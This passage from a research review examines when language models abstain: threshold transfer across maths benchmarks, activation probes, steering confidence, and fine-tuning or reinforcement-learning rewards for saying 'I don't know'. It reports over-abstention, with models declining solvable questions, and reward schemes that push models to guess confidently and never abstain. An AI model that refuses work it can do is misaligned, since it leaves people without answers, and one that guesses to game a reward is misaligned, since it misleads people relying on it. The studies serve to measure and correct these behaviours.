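Tuning on MATH and testing on GSM8K produced the opposite error, too much abstention. R1-Qwen made confident errors on only 0.8% of the GSM8K problems, but it answered just 36% of them, compared with 80% when the threshold was tuned on GSM8K. Gemma's tuning sets contained too many wrong answers on which all 16 solutions agreed. No vote-share threshold can reject those without rejecting every other answer too, so the method defaulted to abstaining on every problem.

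Qwen3-1.7B's threshold held, but its nearly equal accuracy on the two sets was largely the result of a marking fault. The program that extracted the answers sometimes left a stray formatting tag attached, and then marked the answer wrong. With the tag removed, accuracy was 89.2% on GSM8K and 75.9% on MATH. The transfer experiment used the uncorrected marks, which made GSM8K look much harder than it was and probably made the threshold stricter. The 4.3% is therefore poor evidence that a threshold carries over between equally hard sets. The fault may also explain why the same model had 14.0% confident errors on GSM8K, against a 10% target, when the threshold was transferred in the other direction, since some of those "errors" were probably right answers.

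### Retuning with a few hard problems

Gu and colleagues then retuned the threshold on small numbers of labelled MATH problems, with a target of 10%. The table gives the confident-error rate on MATH, with coverage in brackets:

| Model | No MATH labels | 25 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40.9% (99%) | 6.1% (19%) | 6.0% (19%) | 7.0% (22%) |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 26.1% (86%) | 8.4% (41%) | 11.6% (55%) | 11.3% (55%) |
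| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% (70%) | 5.4% (62%) | 8.9% (72%) | 8.4% (72%) |

Twenty-five labelled problems were enough to bring all three models under the target. With so few labels, the threshold can let only one wrong answer through, so it tends to be cautious and the models answer fewer problems. With more labels, R1-Qwen could answer over half the problems, though it slightly exceeded the target.

Retuning the threshold on MATH took few labels, but it cut the share of problems Gemma answered from almost all to one in five. About a third of those answers were still wrong, because the target does not set a minimum accuracy for answered problems. With a 5% target, Gemma abstained on every MATH problem, even when 200 were used for tuning. Many of its wrong answers on MATH had the highest possible confidence, so a threshold could reject them only by rejecting every answer.

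Some of those unanimous errors may also be marking mistakes. Gu and colleagues examined 35 MATH problems where all 16 solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B gave the same answer and the program marked it wrong. At least 24 of those answers were right but written in a different form from the key, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25. If the same happened often with Gemma, its confidence signal is better than its results suggest.

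### Training a probe to predict success

A vote among 16 solutions is a costly confidence signal. A linear probe is much cheaper, because it needs only the activations that the model computes anyway as it reads the question. A researcher trains one as follows:

1. Run a few thousand questions through the model and, for each one, record the activations at one layer after the last word of the question, before the model has written anything. This gives a list of several thousand numbers per question.
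2. Let the model answer each question and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for questions the model went on to get right and low for those it got wrong.

The weighted sum for a new question is the confidence score. The answering model never changes, and the probe can only use information that the activations already contain.

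In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues estimated the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, without reference to any particular answer. Reviewing that work in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Davidov, Cohen and colleagues describe the estimates' calibration as promising but the estimates as weak on new kinds of task.

The same weakness appears in newer open models. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple probe. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right, averaged those for questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as the weights. They trained it on TriviaQA, a broad set of trivia questions, and tested it on six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters:

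| Test questions | AUROC, lowest to highest of the six models |
| --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 |

The probe carried over to most factual questions but was close to useless on school word problems. This may be because word problems require several steps of reasoning. The probe was also weaker on the Olympic questions, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues regard as a harder task with more than one step. A change of subject alone cannot explain the failure on word problems, because the probe ranked simple sums well, and those are also far from trivia.

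A probe trained on GSM8K itself, however, ranked GSM8K answers reasonably well, so the activations did contain the information. The weights learned from different small datasets mostly pointed in unrelated directions, so a probe fitted to one dataset could miss the signal in another. Training on about 2,500 trivia questions gave as good a probe as training on the full set of nearly 50,000, and performance on GSM8K stayed near chance at every size.

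They compared the probe with a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, not the model's activations. On TriviaQA this classifier did slightly better than the probe for most models. On simple sums its AUROC fell to between 0.34 and 0.53, which is worse than guessing for five of the six models. It had presumably learned which trivia topics a model tends to get wrong, which doesn't help with arithmetic. A test on TriviaQA alone would have favoured the classifier for most models, even though it transferred worse than the probe.

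Lugoloobi and colleagues show that a probe trained on mathematics can predict, before a model answers a mathematics problem, whether the answer will be right. They fitted the probe's weights directly to right and wrong outcomes, instead of taking the difference between two averages, and chose the best layer and position on held-out problems. For three small Qwen models, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, depending on the model and on whether its answer was a single response or a majority vote.

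The probe predicted success less well when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. From the lowest setting to the highest, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 and then 0.64. This is probably because the outcome of a long solution depends more on the reasoning steps themselves, which the activations at the end of the question cannot fully reflect.

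A non-linear probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting, which suggests that some of the signal remained in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. But it did worse than the linear probe at the middle setting, and on another set of competition problems it was much worse at predicting how often the model would succeed. The figures for the highest setting are also based partly on very few mistakes, since the model got 28 of the 30 problems right on AIME 2025, one of the three test sets.

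Activations also predict what people find hard better than they predict what the model will get wrong. On problems from a secondary school competition, probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. The two measures diverged as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer and solved more of the problems that students find hard. A system that abstained according to human difficulty would decline many problems that such a model can solve.

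### Confidence before and during reasoning

If a model's success depends on how its solution unfolds, a probe should predict it better once part of the solution is written. Davidov and colleagues trained a small non-linear probe to estimate, after every token, the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops and abstains as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold, which amounts to applying Chow's rule at every token. They prove that with a perfect estimate, this rule never scores worse than answering every question or deciding from the question alone whether to answer.

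They tested it on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The two models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, got 87% and 88% of GSM8K right without abstaining, but only 16% and 43% of OlympiadBench. When each method declined 90% of the OlympiadBench problems, selective accuracy was as follows:

| When the system decides | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never abstains | 16% | 43% |
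| Before reasoning (best method) | 34% | 69% |
| After 100 tokens (best method) | 33% | 75% |
| After any token | 64% | 91% |

Checking the first 100 tokens added little, and nothing for Phi-3. The advantage came from being able to stop at any point, since a solution may go wrong in its second line or near the end. Length may also explain part of the gain. Davidov and colleagues note that wrong solutions tend to be longer, which gives them more chances to fall below the threshold.

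At every abstention rate, the probe trained on GSM8K had selective accuracy on OlympiadBench close to that of a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. It also beat all the methods that decided at a fixed point, even though those had trained on the harder problems. The probe's ranking therefore carried over almost intact despite a large increase in difficulty. This is a better result than the trivia probe's failure on GSM8K would suggest, but the two experiments differ in more than the size of the shift. The successful probe was tested within mathematics, the subject it was trained on, and had access to the solution in progress.

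The old threshold can be unsuitable for harder problems even if the confidence ranking carries over. These thresholds set the share of problems the model declines, not the share of its answers that are wrong. On GSM8K, declining 10% of the problems brings selective accuracy to 92%. Phi-3 can solve only 16 of every 100 OlympiadBench problems, so if it declined 10 and answered 90, at least 82% of its answers would be wrong even with a perfect ranking. The probe's raw scores were also unreliable as probabilities, so Davidov and colleagues had to rescale them with labelled answers to estimate the accuracy at each threshold.

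### Which fails more

The threshold fails more consistently than the signal. In the two transfers from GSM8K to MATH without a serious marking fault, the threshold missed a 5% target by factors of three and seven. Both times, the increase in mistakes contributed more to the miss than the weaker signal did, as we would expect with a fixed cut-off. The threshold is also easier to fix than the signal, requiring about 25 labelled problems.

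Results for the signal are more mixed. It held up well when a probe was moved from school problems to olympiad problems, and fairly well for R1-Qwen's votes, but it weakened badly for Gemma's votes and almost vanished when a trivia probe was applied to word problems. A developer therefore cannot assume that the signal will carry over, and a few labelled hard problems help to check its ranking as well as to set the threshold. When the ranking has failed, retuning the threshold can still meet the error target, but only by declining most questions, as with Gemma.

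None of these experiments changed difficulty alone. The subject and type of passage also changed between SQuAD and the other reading sets, and the whole task changed between trivia and GSM8K. GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench are the closest comparisons because all three are mathematics, but the competition problems cover different topics and have answers in more varied forms, which makes them harder to mark. A cleaner test would tune the threshold on two-step word problems and apply it to eight-step ones.

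### Whether models act on their own confidence

In all the tests above, an external rule decided when to abstain. When a model makes the decision itself, it may have a good confidence signal but not use it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a hint that models do use it. Some of their models occasionally answered "I don't know" although the prompt required an answer, and these cases had the lowest probe scores, below those of ordinary wrong answers. But this is only a correlation, and something else about the questions could have caused both the low scores and the abstentions.

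Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain, using a single set of factual questions with four options each. They first recorded each model's confidence in its answers, then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could find relevant facts. Once they had accounted for confidence, difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction.

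To test whether confidence affects abstention, they changed it directly in Gemma 3 27B, a model whose activations they could edit. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, and computed the average difference in activations between the two groups. Then, while the model worked on 500 other questions, they added this difference to its activations to raise its confidence or subtracted it to lower its confidence. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, 66.5% with the strongest reduction in confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest increase. In a statistical breakdown, they attributed about two-thirds of the effect to the change in confidence and a quarter to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

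This is good evidence that the edited activations control abstention, but it is less clear that they represent the model's confidence in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. The edit may therefore push the model directly towards or away from abstaining, as well as changing how sure it is of its answer.

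Abstaining at low confidence also improved accuracy less than one might expect. As Gemma's coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, its selective accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the answers it withheld at low confidence were nearly as good as those it gave. Its confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones here (AUROC about 0.62). GPT-4o had a much better signal, with an AUROC of 0.90 on separate questions from the same source, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1% when it could abstain. It gave 63% fewer wrong answers but also 53% fewer right ones. A strict cut-off on a signal that good would normally remove nearly all the wrong answers and keep most of the right ones.

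The prompt may partly explain this, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. The models' decisions also depended on more than one signal. When Kumaran and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence in words, the rating helped predict abstention even after they accounted for the probabilities, though it predicted whether the answer was right less well than the probabilities did.

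In the last experiment, the researchers told the models which confidence threshold to use, from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds produced more abstentions, but the models did not apply them as stated. At an instructed threshold of 46%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident, though it should always have answered. Gemma 3 27B abstained too rarely, on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings of the instruction. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

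## Teaching abstention by example, then testing on harder questions

Kumaran and colleagues found that prompt instructions gave them only rough control over when a model abstains. Developers can instead fine-tune a model on examples of abstention, and several research groups have tested how far the habit generalizes.

### How developers build the examples

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023) introduced a version of this training that later studies often use as a standard method. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the same two stages as the opening arithmetic example: finding the questions the model gets wrong, then fine-tuning it to answer those with "I don't know".

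Questions that a model finds easy supply few "I don't know" examples. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B correctly answered 90.6% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 58.7% of the competition problems in MATH, so it would supply about 94 such examples per thousand GSM8K problems and 413 per thousand MATH problems. Some of the 94 would be mislabeled, because automatic marking sometimes rejects a right answer in an unexpected form. Mislabeled examples teach the model to decline problems it can solve, and they make up a larger share of the "I don't know" examples when real failures are rare. The developer can repeat the "I don't know" examples or discard some of the others, but neither adds new kinds of failure.

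If the model learns from these labels to decline when its confidence is low, the habit should carry over to harder problems as long as its confidence still tracks whether it is right. If it instead learns to decline problems with large numbers or long wording, a test on new problems from the same source may not reveal this.

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on other datasets and concluded that abstention is a "meta-skill" that generalises to new tasks. The title of *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) suggests a possible explanation. If the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning determine what a model writes when it lacks the relevant knowledge, then labelling them "I don't know" could make that the model's default response to anything unfamiliar. This would help with obscure facts, but it might help less with an olympiad problem about whole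 numbers and remainders, where every concept is familiar and the reasoning is hard.

Other results are less encouraging. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning for honesty often generalised poorly in its experiments.

### Scoring the trained model

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) introduced three scores for this kind of training. The prudence score measures how often the model declines questions it cannot answer. The over-conservativeness score measures how often the trained model declines questions that the original model could answer. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

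In terms of the pass rates *r* and *w* for right and wrong answers, prudence is roughly 1 − *w* and over-conservativeness is roughly 1 − *r*, so the honesty score is about ½ + (*r* − *w*)/2. A model that either answers everything or declines everything scores 50%.

Like AUROC, the honesty score does not depend on how many questions the model can answer. In the earlier example with *r* = 95% and *w* = 40%, the score stays at 77.5% while the confident-error rate rises from 4% to 36%.

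### An early test with arithmetic

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested whether a trained confidence signal survives a change in difficulty. They trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to state how confident it was in its answers. The model never abstained, so the experiment tests only the confidence signal, not a threshold for abstaining or whether the model would act on the signal.

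Lin and colleagues' test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of arithmetic task, which they divided further by the size and format of the numbers. The training set, Add-subtract, covered addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. They took 100 questions of each type, recorded GPT-3's answers, and labelled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. An answer that correctly rounded 57,368 to the nearest hundred, for example, had a confidence label of 19%, because GPT-3 got only 19% of such questions right. This gave about 10,000 examples, though they stopped training after about 2,700.

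They then tested the model on two other sets:

- Multi-answer has questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. It was *easier* for GPT-3 than the training set, with a median accuracy across question types of 65%, compared with 21% for Add-subtract.
- Multiply-divide has questions with one right answer, such as finding a remainder or a percentage. It was harder than the training set, but only slightly.

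GPT-3's average accuracies can be inferred from the published scores of a baseline that reports the same confidence *c* for every answer. If the model's accuracy is *a*, this baseline's mean squared error is *a*(1 − *a*) + (*a* − *c*)². By this calculation, GPT-3 got about 26% of Add-subtract, 58% of Multi-answer and 18% of Multiply-divide questions right. Accuracy therefore fell by about 8 percentage points from Add-subtract to Multiply-divide, a much smaller shift in difficulty than from school problems to olympiad problems.

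The table gives two kinds of error, both multiplied by 100. Lower is better for both. Squared error compares the confidence in each answer with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration error compares average confidence with accuracy within groups of answers.

| Source of confidence | Easier set: squared error | Easier set: calibration error | Harder set: squared error | Harder set: calibration error |
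| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to state a percentage | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Trained to choose one of five levels | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Trained to label its answer true or false | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalises reasonably well to both sets. The evidence is good for the easier set, where the stated percentages had by far the lowest errors. On the harder set, the percentages had no lower squared error than a single fixed confidence, and more than twice its calibration error. The probability that GPT-3 gave to its own answer, without any training, had the lowest squared error there.

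The untrained probability did badly on the easier set partly because questions in that set can have many right answers. The model divides its probability among them, so each one gets a low probability even if the model is very likely to be right. Stated confidence avoids this problem, so some of its advantage on Multi-answer comes from the type of question rather than its difficulty.

The training did more than teach GPT-3 that large numbers are hard. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its squared error on the harder set was 17.7, higher than for either form of GPT-3's stated confidence. Putting 50 examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, worked almost as well as the full training. Those examples cover only a small part of the range of tasks and number sizes, so GPT-3 probably already had some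 information about which answers were right.

Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and tested it on the somewhat easier Add-subtract set. Its stated percentages had a squared error of 17.0 there, compared with 20.1 for a fixed confidence. But on Multi-answer, the squared error was 36.3, compared with 22.0 after training on Add-subtract. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the training labels. GPT-3 gets so many Multiply-divide questions wrong that confidences above 50% hardly appear in the training data, and the trained model seems to state only percentages that appeared there.

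The same limit could cause trouble in the opposite case, when a developer trains on problems that the model nearly always solves. Most labels will then be above 80%, so the model will have had little practice stating low confidence when it meets harder problems. An R-Tuning dataset built from such easy problems would likewise contain few "I don't know" examples.

### Easy and hard questions about dates

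Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models to abstain on questions of one difficulty level and tested them on another. They used TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that change over time, each paired with a long passage. The Easy questions usually name a date or period, such as "Who was married to Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974?" The Hard questions use vaguer references, such as "after October 1969" or "the early 1980s", so the model has to work out which facts apply. Because both sets use the same kind of question and passage, this comparison isolates difficulty better than a move from trivia to arithmetic would.

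Some questions have no answer, so the correct response is "No Answer". For instance, Anna Karina had no spouse from 1966 to 1967, because she divorced in 1965 and remarried in 1968. The models had to learn to recognise these cases, whereas an R-Tuning dataset also labels answerable questions "I don't know" if the model gets them wrong.

Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of training. In the supervised fine-tuning arm, they trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the questions and their reference answers, including "No Answer". In the reinforcement learning arm, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in two steps:

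1. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer. This left 2,119 for Easy and 1,045 for Hard.
2. They applied reinforcement learning, scoring four of the model's responses to each question.

The main reward gave 1 for "No Answer" on an unanswerable question. On an answerable question, it gave up to 1 for word overlap with the reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, and another 1 for an exact match. Answering an unanswerable question or declining an answerable one earned nothing. Every response could also earn 0.5 for the right format.

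Under this reward, a model never gains by declining an answerable question that is too hard for it. Even a wrong answer may earn some reward by sharing a word or two with the reference. The training can therefore teach a model to recognise unanswerable questions, but it discourages abstention on answerable questions beyond the model's ability.

### Did training on Easy work on Hard?

The cross-difficulty results are exact-match scores, the share of responses that match the reference:

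| Model and training | Exact match on Easy | Exact match on Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no training | 39.95% | 29.95% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on the same set, main reward | 43.41% | 35.75% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on the same set, word overlap only | 42.74% | 26.67% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on the other set | 27.88% | 29.84% |
| 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning on the same set | 1.81% | 3.95% |
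| 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning on the other set | 3.98% | 2.66% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on Easy works well on Hard. In their comparison, the model trained on Easy scores 29.84% on Hard, while the model trained on Hard scores 26.67%. However, the 26.67% matches the run that rewarded answers only for word overlap. With the main reward, the model trained on Hard scores 35.75%, about 6 percentage points more than the model trained on Easy.

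The model trained on Easy may also have used the weaker reward. If so, the original comparison is fair but concerns a reward that works badly on Hard. Zhou and colleagues do not report a Hard score for a model trained on Easy with the main reward, which would settle the question. The results show that much of the answering skill carried over, since 29.84% is about the same as GPT-4o's score.

The exact-match scores don't show whether abstention carried over, because they count a correct "No Answer" the same as any other correct answer. A model could score well on Hard while answering nearly every unanswerable question. The supervised results are even less informative, since the fine-tuned models scored far below the 11.24% that a model would get on Easy by always writing "No Answer". Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to produce text that resembles the reference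 answers but doesn't match them exactly.

Zhou and colleagues do report abstention for models trained and tested at the same difficulty level. On Easy, reinforcement learning produced more correct abstentions than supervised fine-tuning. On Hard, the model answered many more of the unanswerable questions instead of abstaining. The researchers suggest that a speculative answer is easier to produce than a correct abstention when the reasoning is complex. The difficulty of the training questions therefore affected what the model learned, even when the test questions were equally difficult.

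### Abstention on other subjects

Zhou and colleagues tested whether abstention carried over to other subjects. The clearest results are for SQuAD 2.0, the version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. Their sample had 1,531 unanswerable questions and 1,469 answerable ones:

| Model and training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, no training | 1,266 (83%) | 1,047 (71%) |
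| 1.5B, supervised on Easy | 1,052 (69%) | 665 (45%) |
| 1.5B, supervised on Hard | 889 (58%) | 578 (39%) |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on Easy | 11 (0.7%) | 4 (0.3%) |
| 7B, no training | 193 (13%) | 19 (1%) |
| 7B, supervised on Easy | 1,062 (69%) | 330 (22%) |
| 7B, supervised on Hard | 1,031 (67%) | 359 (24%) |

The untrained model abstained far too often, declining 2,313 of the 3,000 questions, including most of the answerable ones. It was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so its 1,266 correct abstentions showed little skill. After reinforcement learning on Easy, the model almost never abstained, and correct abstentions fell to 11. Training on Hard had the same effect, leaving only one correct abstention.

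Supervised fine-tuning helped more than the raw counts suggest. The 7B model declined a larger share of unanswerable questions than answerable ones, and training on Easy widened that gap from 11 to 47 percentage points. The 1.5B model's gap widened from 11 to 23 points, even though its number of correct abstentions fell. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalise to other domains, but their supervised models became better at recognising unanswerable SQuAD questions.

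SQuAD resembles TimeQA in that the model has to check whether a passage contains the answer. The other two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, were multiple-choice sets in which Zhou and colleagues had removed the correct option from some questions. The 7B model trained on Easy declined only 42 of 241 unanswerable questions on MMLU and 33 of 240 on HellaSwag. It declined more than it had before training, but still answered over four-fifths of them.

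### How many training questions should be unanswerable?

The loss of abstention after reinforcement learning may come partly from the mix of training questions. Only 12.4% of the questions in the Easy training set are unanswerable, so a model that never abstains loses little reward. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the training on a smaller set with 50% unanswerable questions, and tested both models on Easy:

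| Unanswerable share in training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.4% | 123 of 322 | 228 of 2,544 | 43.41% |
| 50% | 322 of 322 | 2,544 of 2,544 | 11.24% |

The first model failed to abstain on most of the unanswerable questions, and about two-thirds of its abstentions were on answerable ones. The second declined every question, so its exact-match score of 11.24% is the share of test questions with no answer. On the balanced training set, always writing "No Answer" earns an average reward of 0.5 before the format reward, and the model can learn this much faster than it can learn to answer questions about dates. Che and colleagues predict a similar collapse for a related reward.

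Testing only two proportions can't show whether a mix in between would work. The results do show that a developer can't fix a shortage of abstention examples just by raising their share to half. Zhou and colleagues made the balanced set by discarding answerable questions, which left it much smaller, so the two runs also differ in the amount of data.

### Training on one unanswerable problem

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) changed when a model abstains by training it on a single problem. The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, but the price of the first 16 minutes is missing.

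The method needs no labels or reference answers, because the model serves as its own teacher:

1. Li and Gu make a frozen copy of the model and give it an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it is not.
2. The original model, without the instruction, writes 32 solutions to the payphone problem.
3. At each token of these solutions, they compare the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
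4. They adjust the original model so that its probabilities move closer to those of the instructed copy, and repeat this ten times.

They tested the result on 340 solvable and 404 unanswerable questions from seven sources, including school mathematics, history and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Result | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
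| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 190 | 348 | 193 | 347 |
| Solvable questions answered correctly | 308 | 296 | 313 | 303 |
| Solvable questions declined | 0 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Solvable questions answered wrongly or left unfinished | 32 | 33 | 27 | 28 |

After training on the single payphone problem, both models declined far more of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3-4B declined 86.1% of them, compared with 74.8% when the instruction was put in the prompt instead and 76.7% after self-distillation on more than a thousand mixed problems. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved less, and its overall accuracy peaked after four updates and then fell.

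The missing information caused the change. When Li and Gu restored the sentence with the initial price and repeated the training, Qwen3-4B declined no more unanswerable questions than before. A short prompt without arithmetic, asking which option someone had chosen under an unstated rule, worked nearly as well as the payphone problem. But two of the other unanswerable problems they tried produced almost no gain.

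### Missing premises and hard questions

Training on the payphone problem barely changed the number of wrong answers to solvable questions, which went from 32 to 33 for Qwen3-4B and from 27 to 28 for Qwen3-8B. The models declined a few more questions and gave slightly fewer right answers. If the training had taught them to abstain whenever they were likely to be wrong, the number of wrong answers should have fallen.

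The results on GPQA, which has harder questions, show the same pattern. After training, Qwen3-4B declined 29 of the 40 unanswerable GPQA questions, nearly three times as many as before. Its overall score implies that it answered 18 of the 40 solvable ones correctly and either declined or got wrong the other 22. It declined only 11 solvable questions in the whole test, so it must have answered at least 11 of those 22 incorrectly.

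An unanswerable question can be easy to recognise even when its subject is hard. One GPQA item asks for "its oscillation frequency" and offers four formulas, without mentioning what is oscillating. Noticing this omission takes no knowledge of physics. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that the question did not specify a system, but it assumed one anyway and chose an option after more than 3,500 tokens. After training, it abstained after 919 tokens. The subject had changed from phone calls to graduate physics, but the model had to detect much the same problem.

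A small amount of training was enough because the original model's activations already separated solvable from unanswerable questions very well. Li and Gu trained probes on those activations to distinguish the two, and the probes had an average AUROC of 0.957. The same probes averaged 0.955 on the trained model.

Training made the model more likely to abstain when it noted that information was missing. Before training, Qwen3-4B noted the missing information in its reasoning on 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of them. After training, it noted the problem on 356 and gave an unsupported answer to only 16. This is strong evidence that a little training can correct this failure to abstain and that the correction carries over to other subjects.

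Teaching abstention by example would help with hard questions only if the model also had a reliable signal that its answer was likely to be wrong. The evidence that models have such a signal is much weaker. For example, probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia questions were close to chance on school word problems.

Li and Gu do report that models trained further on the same problem declined more of the solvable questions in GPQA, a hard benchmark. They suggest that gaps in a model's knowledge can resemble missing premises. They count every such abstention as a mistake, but some may have been useful if the model would otherwise have answered incorrectly. To find out, a researcher could check the original model's answers to each declined question.

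### Which training examples change abstention

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to look for the examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set that most affect abstention on 300 questions. Most of these questions are unanswerable or rest on a false premise. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more.

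From 64,000 training examples, the researchers selected the 1,600 estimated to help abstention most and the 1,600 estimated to harm it most. They then retrained four open models after changing one of these groups. In some runs they deleted the examples or doubled their weight. In others they kept the questions but replaced the responses with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer".

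Deleting or reweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable test questions that each model declined:

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random responses replaced | "Helpful" responses replaced | "Harmful" responses replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
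| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Changing 2.5% of the responses was enough to raise abstention considerably if Luo and colleagues chose the right questions. Many of the selected questions had no clear answer, and the original responses had answered some of them anyway. The gains came with some over-abstention. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 71% with the "helpful" group and 68% with the "harmful" group.

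The improvement was largest on the kinds of question Luo and colleagues targeted. On questions with missing context, replacing the selected responses was no more reliable than replacing random ones, and often less effective. This fits the results of Li and Gu, who trained on examples with a missing premise and tested mainly on questions with missing information. In both studies, abstention transferred more clearly to new subjects than to new reasons for abstaining.

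Luo and colleagues did not vary difficulty, but one of their findings bears on choosing training examples by difficulty. The examples they selected using OLMo2-1B generally also worked better than random ones for retraining the other three models. Questions that nobody can answer suit all four models equally well, but examples chosen because they were too hard for the smallest model would probably transfer less well, since the larger models may be able to answer them.

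## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

The payphone training taught models to notice missing information, but it barely changed how often they gave wrong answers to hard questions. Reinforcement learning can target those wrong answers directly, because the developer rewards each response according to whether it is right, wrong or an abstention.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

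The guessing incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe applies at every level of difficulty. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, even a blind guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 on average. The expected reward for guessing is lower on hard questions, but it is never lower than the reward for abstaining, so this scoring gives the model no incentive to abstain.

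*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Before training, the model abstained on 6% of the test questions and answered 55% wrongly. Afterwards, it never abstained and answered 44% wrongly. It made fewer errors only because its accuracy rose from 39% to 56%.

According to Che and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers, giving abstentions zero or partial credit, and telling the model the stakes. A ternary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer implements the first two parts. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

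A higher reward for abstaining raises the confidence threshold for answering. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three rewards on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents for the model to consult. Abstentions earned −0.5, 0 or 0.5, setting thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The trained models' abstention rate rose with the reward, from 15% to 24% and then 34%, but their selective accuracy rose much less, from 68% to 74% and then 76%.

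### Eight answers to an easy question and a hard one

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training question, the current model generates a group of responses, often eight. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

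Suppose the model attempts one easy question and one hard question eight times each, under the ternary reward:

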